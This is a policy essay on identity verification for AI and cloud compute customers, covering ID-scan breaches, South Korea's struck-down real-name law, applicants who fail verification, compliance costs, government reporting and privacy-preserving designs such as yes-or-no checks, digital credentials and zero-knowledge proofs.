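In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord announced that an intruder had accessed users' data through a customer-service contractor and wanted a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) reports that the hackers claim to have 2.1 million IDs, that Discord rejects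 this claim, and that the contractor denies anyone broke into its systems.

The contractor had the photos because it handled appeals about users' ages. A company that deletes every document after an automated check can still accumulate IDs from people who fail the check and appeal. AI suppliers face the same problem. Persona, an outside company, checks and stores ID images for Anthropic, whose staff can open a user's records there to review an appeal. Persona presumably has to keep the images for as long as an appeal is possible.

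A much larger theft came to light in September 2026 at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that scans driving licences for banks, gun shops and cannabis retailers. Hackers had access to part of its cloud system from April to September, and a criminal marketplace offered scans of more than 153 million licences for sale. In *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, Krebs (2026) explains that IDScan kept every scan by default, and that customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that setting. Those who paid more could choose to store nothing. In *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, Smalley (2026) adds that the company told search engines not to index its notice about the theft.

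Thefts like this also weaken identity checks elsewhere. Some of the stolen scans included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that document readers check, so a forger could use them as a template. A presidential advisory committee had warned in 2023 that identity checks at cloud providers would increase demand for stolen identities, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited that warning to the Commerce Department.

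In November 2026 members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan, Persona and three other companies to ask how they store and share data. Persona is the most relevant of these to AI compute because OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. There appears to be no public report of ID images being stolen from Persona, but in February researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files on the open internet. The files listed 269 kinds of check, including face comparisons against watchlists (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). Persona's chief executive replied that the files were website code already on every user's device, and that each client chooses only some of the checks. That is a reasonable answer about security, but a person who uploads a passport still can't easily tell which checks the client chose.

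### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea tried mandatory identity checks on a national scale. From 2007, large websites had to verify people before letting them post publicly. The aim was to reduce defamation and abuse by making users easier to trace. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5* (2023), an English translation of the 2012 ruling on the law, describes how it worked:

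1. The regulator estimated each website's daily visitors. The law at first applied to portals and video sites with 300,000 a day and news sites with 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153.
2. A user who wanted to post typically gave a name and resident registration number, which a credit-rating agency checked. Users could still post under a pseudonym.
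3. The website kept the identifying information until six months after the post came down. If the post stayed up, the website might have to keep it forever.
4. A website that ignored an order to comply could face a fine of up to 30 million won.

In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of Nate, a search portal, and Cyworld, a social network. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Get Personal Information on 35 Million South Korean Users* lists names, phone numbers, email addresses, and encrypted passwords and registration numbers. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. The law probably doesn't explain why the companies held all the stolen records, because the regulator didn't apply it to social networking services. But the government took the connection seriously enough to plan the law's repeal within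 weeks, Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011) reported.

The Constitutional Court struck the law down first, unanimously, on 23 August 2012. The judges did not mention the Nate and Cyworld theft, but they counted the risk of leaks against the law. They also found that the law restricted anonymous speech, pushed Korean users towards foreign websites, and stopped foreigners without a registration number from posting. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in abusive posts. The judges added that police could usually trace offenders through their IP addresses, and that offenders could defeat the check by using someone else's registration number.

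The ruling is a weak precedent against checking the identity of a company that wants 500 chips, since renting chips is very different from posting an opinion. It is more relevant to broad schemes like the 2024 US proposal for cloud providers, which would cover hosting for small websites and some tools people use to stay anonymous online. The same court later upheld narrower identity checks, on public institutions' message boards, by five votes to four, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

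The Korean government quadrupled the number of websites covered just by changing the threshold in its decree. An AI rule that begins with a few frontier developers could expand in the same way.

### Honest customers who can't pass

Foreigners in Korea failed the check because they lacked the right kind of number. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept IDs from many countries, but only physical documents with a photo. People fail if they have only a digital licence, or if their country isn't on OpenAI's list. A refugee whose passport has expired and whose government won't renew it also fails, unless the host country has issued another accepted document. OpenAI accepts residence permits, which should help many migrants.

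People with valid documents can also be blocked. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a customer on OpenAI's developer forum reported that after a failed face comparison, none of the organization's owners could start a new check, including the person who should have taken the original one. Support staff seemed unable to reset the check.

The owner of another business, whose account was older than ChatGPT, had used an ID to verify a personal account, and the business account then failed verification. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, another forum user suggested finding a different ID or waiting 90 days. OpenAI now allows only one verification per person, so waiting wouldn't help. A large firm can ask another employee to verify, but somebody who runs a company alone has to choose which account to verify, the personal one or the business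 one.

Some failures were software faults. OpenAI_Support (2025), in *“Verify Organization” Issue*, told customers in November that OpenAI was looking into the problem. A related thread about organizations that couldn't verify had more than 8,500 views by the following April. Views are a poor measure of refusals, since one developer may open a thread repeatedly. OpenAI doesn't publish how many honest applicants it turns away.

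The public cases mostly involve small businesses, and much less is known about researchers. Academics would face the same rules, and might also struggle to find someone at the university willing to verify a shared account with a personal passport. Refused customers keep their existing access, so a developer might miss only the newest models, but that could still be serious for a safety researcher who needs to test them.

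### Who pays for the checks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, reported one member's estimate that a small provider would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification program. At $1 million, a provider with 2,000 customers would spend $500 per customer, while a large cloud company with two million customers could spend ten times as much in total but only $5 per customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the checks especially burdensome for small businesses.

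The coalition also cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells software for customer checks. Banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review, whereas Commerce had assumed about $39 and 20 minutes. A bank reviewing a multinational company does far more work than a web host confirming a name and address. The bank figures are a better guide to the cost of tracing the ownership of Tessaly, the hypothetical X-ray company with a parent in Shenzhen.

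Supporters of high thresholds can reply that most firms would never need to do such a review. The US remote-access rule requires a license for Chinese customers above the equivalent of 758 H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting that many for 90 days costs about $3.3 million, so even a $4,500 review would add 0.14 percent to the cost. A small provider with three customers of this size could hire an outside investigator instead of building a $1 million system.

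This seems right about money, but a 210-day review would last more than twice as long as the rental. Large clouds also have an advantage because they can check a regular customer once and then serve it for years. High thresholds spare small firms only by exempting small customers, including hackers who rent single servers.

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF expected American providers to struggle with registration documents in many languages and to lose law-abiding foreign customers to foreign competitors that didn't ask for identification. It also warned that European governments, which already distrust American clouds because of US powers to demand data, would have another reason to favour their own.

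These were predictions, but something similar happened in Korea. YouTube turned off uploads for users who had selected Korea as their country, so that it wouldn't have to verify them. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) reports that Korean portals complained for years that users were leaving for foreign sites. A company that needs thousands of advanced chips can't switch as easily as a website user, because it has few suppliers to choose from. A rule that covers American chips abroad, as the remote-access rule does, also leaves fewer suppliers that don't check their customers.

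### When the government learns who computes what

A supplier that keeps records gives them to investigators who come with a legal demand. The 2024 US proposal would go further by making cloud providers report some foreign customers' training runs automatically. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, argued that this would force providers to break another law:

1. Many cloud providers are "remote computing services" under the Stored Communications Act.
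2. That act requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before it can make such a provider hand over a customer's name, address or payment details. There are exceptions for emergencies and consent, among others, but the group thought none of them applied.
3. The proposal would make providers send Commerce these details without any of those orders.
4. Commerce relied on a general law about national emergencies, which can't override the specific protections in the act.

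The group also objected that the reporting duty was too broad. It would apply to models with "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity, a category that included producing disinformation, so nearly any model that writes text might qualify.

Commerce could keep the reporting requirement from being too broad by setting a high computing threshold, as it planned to do. That wouldn't resolve the argument about subpoenas, which applies equally to a single report about one company. To address that argument, Congress could create an explicit exception, or Commerce could limit automatic reports to information that doesn't identify the customer and seek a subpoena when something looks worrying. The Center for Democracy & Technology had no such legal objection to requiring providers to keep records.

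Foreign customers also have commercial reasons to object. American officials would learn from a report when a company planned to train a model and on what chips, and ITIF notes that such plans can be trade secrets. An American company would not want Beijing to receive the same information about its training runs.

For individuals, the bigger worry is what happens to records after their original purpose has passed. Open Net, which grew out of the legal challenge to Korea's law, says authorities obtained the identities behind several million web pages a year, without warrants and without telling the authors. Under the US proposal, providers would keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, argued that providers would end up collecting Americans' details too, and that Commerce had no authority to require this.

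### Ways to check while learning less

The simplest improvement is to delete more. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted providers to destroy documents promptly once they had confirmed that a customer was a US person. A supplier can also arrange never to receive the documents:

| Design | What the supplier learns | Whom its users must trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside firm checks the ID and keeps it | The result, and the ID itself if staff open the file | The firm and the supplier's staff | Anthropic's identity checks |
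| An outside firm answers yes or no and deletes the ID | The answer | The firm | Anthropic's age checks |
| A digital credential reveals one attribute | That attribute, and a signature it may be able to recognise later | The issuer and the phone | Yoti's "over 18" credential; some digital driving licences |
| A cryptographic proof | Only that the statement is true | The issuer, the phone and the proof software | Age checks with Google Wallet |

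#### A third party that answers yes or no

Anthropic already uses this design to check users' ages. When it suspects that a Claude user is under 18, it disables the account and sends a link to Yoti, an age-checking company. The user can photograph an ID, share an "over 18" credential from Yoti's app, or take a selfie from which software estimates their age. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, Yoti deletes the images and personal data after the check, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail result.

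A breach at Anthropic would not expose ID images from these checks. Anthropic may still be able to identify a paying user from a bank card, and Yoti knows, at least briefly, that a particular person wants to use Claude. Users also have to take Yoti's word that it deletes the images, because they can't test this themselves as an auditor could.

If an identity check tells a supplier only that a customer passed, investigators have no name to follow up. The supplier also can't keep out a banned user, because the same person would pass again. Yoti or a similar firm could solve the second problem by giving each person a code that stays the same every time they are checked for that supplier, but it would have to keep some record of the person to do so.

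#### Digital credentials that reveal one attribute

A digital credential moves the check to the customer's phone. Suppose an API provider needs to know whether someone is a US citizen. One common method works like this:

1. A passport office takes each fact about the holder separately, adds a random number to it, and converts the pair into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. It signs the list of codes. Without the random numbers, a supplier could work out a hidden nationality by trying every country until a code matched.
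2. The phone stores the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. When the supplier asks about citizenship, the phone sends the list, the word "American" and the random number that goes with it.
4. The supplier recalculates the code, finds it on the list and checks the passport office's signature. It never sees the name or date of birth.
5. The phone signs a fresh message with a secret key in its hardware, so a thief who copied the files alone couldn't use them.

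The passport office doesn't need to know where the holder uses the credential. But if the phone sends the same signed list every time, two suppliers can compare lists and recognise the same person. Issuers can avoid this by giving each phone a batch of single-use credentials.

McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, sees the IDScan breach as a reason to adopt credentials like these. But OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse mobile driving licences in their identity checks, so users have to send a complete image of a physical document. The companies may have good reasons, such as the variety of formats and the need to compare a face.

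A credential can also prove the wrong fact. Under the June 2026 order against Anthropic, a French engineer in Chicago would have needed a credential based on her green card, not her passport. No widely used credential appears to show specifically whether someone is a US person.

#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement might be "I hold a document, signed by the US passport office, that gives my nationality as American." The person's phone uses the document to calculate a proof, and the supplier checks it with the passport office's public key. The supplier never sees the document or its signature, so it can't compare them with another supplier's records.

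The phone can also combine a secret from the document with the supplier's name to produce a code. A document always gives the same code at OpenAI and an unrelated one at Anthropic. OpenAI could therefore limit each person to one account, and keep a banned user out, without knowing anyone's name. A person with two passports might get two accounts, but that is a small weakness compared with a market in stolen scans.

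Google introduced proofs of this kind for age checks in its Wallet app in 2025. Some other apps can read the signed data on a passport's chip and prove the holder's nationality. No leading AI supplier appears to use such proofs to check citizenship. The proofs depend on complicated software, and a mistake in it could let people prove false statements. They also don't stop an American from passing the check and then lending the account to a friend abroad.

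A proof, like a yes-or-no answer, doesn't give investigators a name. A supplier could require users to leave an encrypted copy of their identity with a trustee, who would decrypt it only on a court order. That would again create a store of identities for thieves to attack, though they would also need the trustee's key. The extra risk may be worthwhile when someone wants a model that writes working cyberattacks, but it hardly seems so for a student using an ordinary chatbot.

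#### Why these designs can't find a hidden owner

Tessaly's managing director could use any of these methods to prove that she is a citizen of Singapore, but that would reveal nothing about the robot maker in Shenzhen. Giving Tessaly its own digital credential would not help either. A company register can sign a statement about who owns Tessaly's shares, but if the register has only recorded what Tessaly declared, the signature proves only that nobody has altered the declaration since, and the declaration itself could be false.

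An outside investigator could trace the owners and tell the cloud provider only whether Tessaly's ultimate parent is in a restricted country. This would protect the names of honest shareholders, which companies often consider commercially sensitive. But the investigator would still have to search registers and question the company, which is slow, and a later sale could make the answer wrong. The provider also couldn't safely rely on the answer if its own staff had seen log-ins from Shenzhen or payments from the robot maker.
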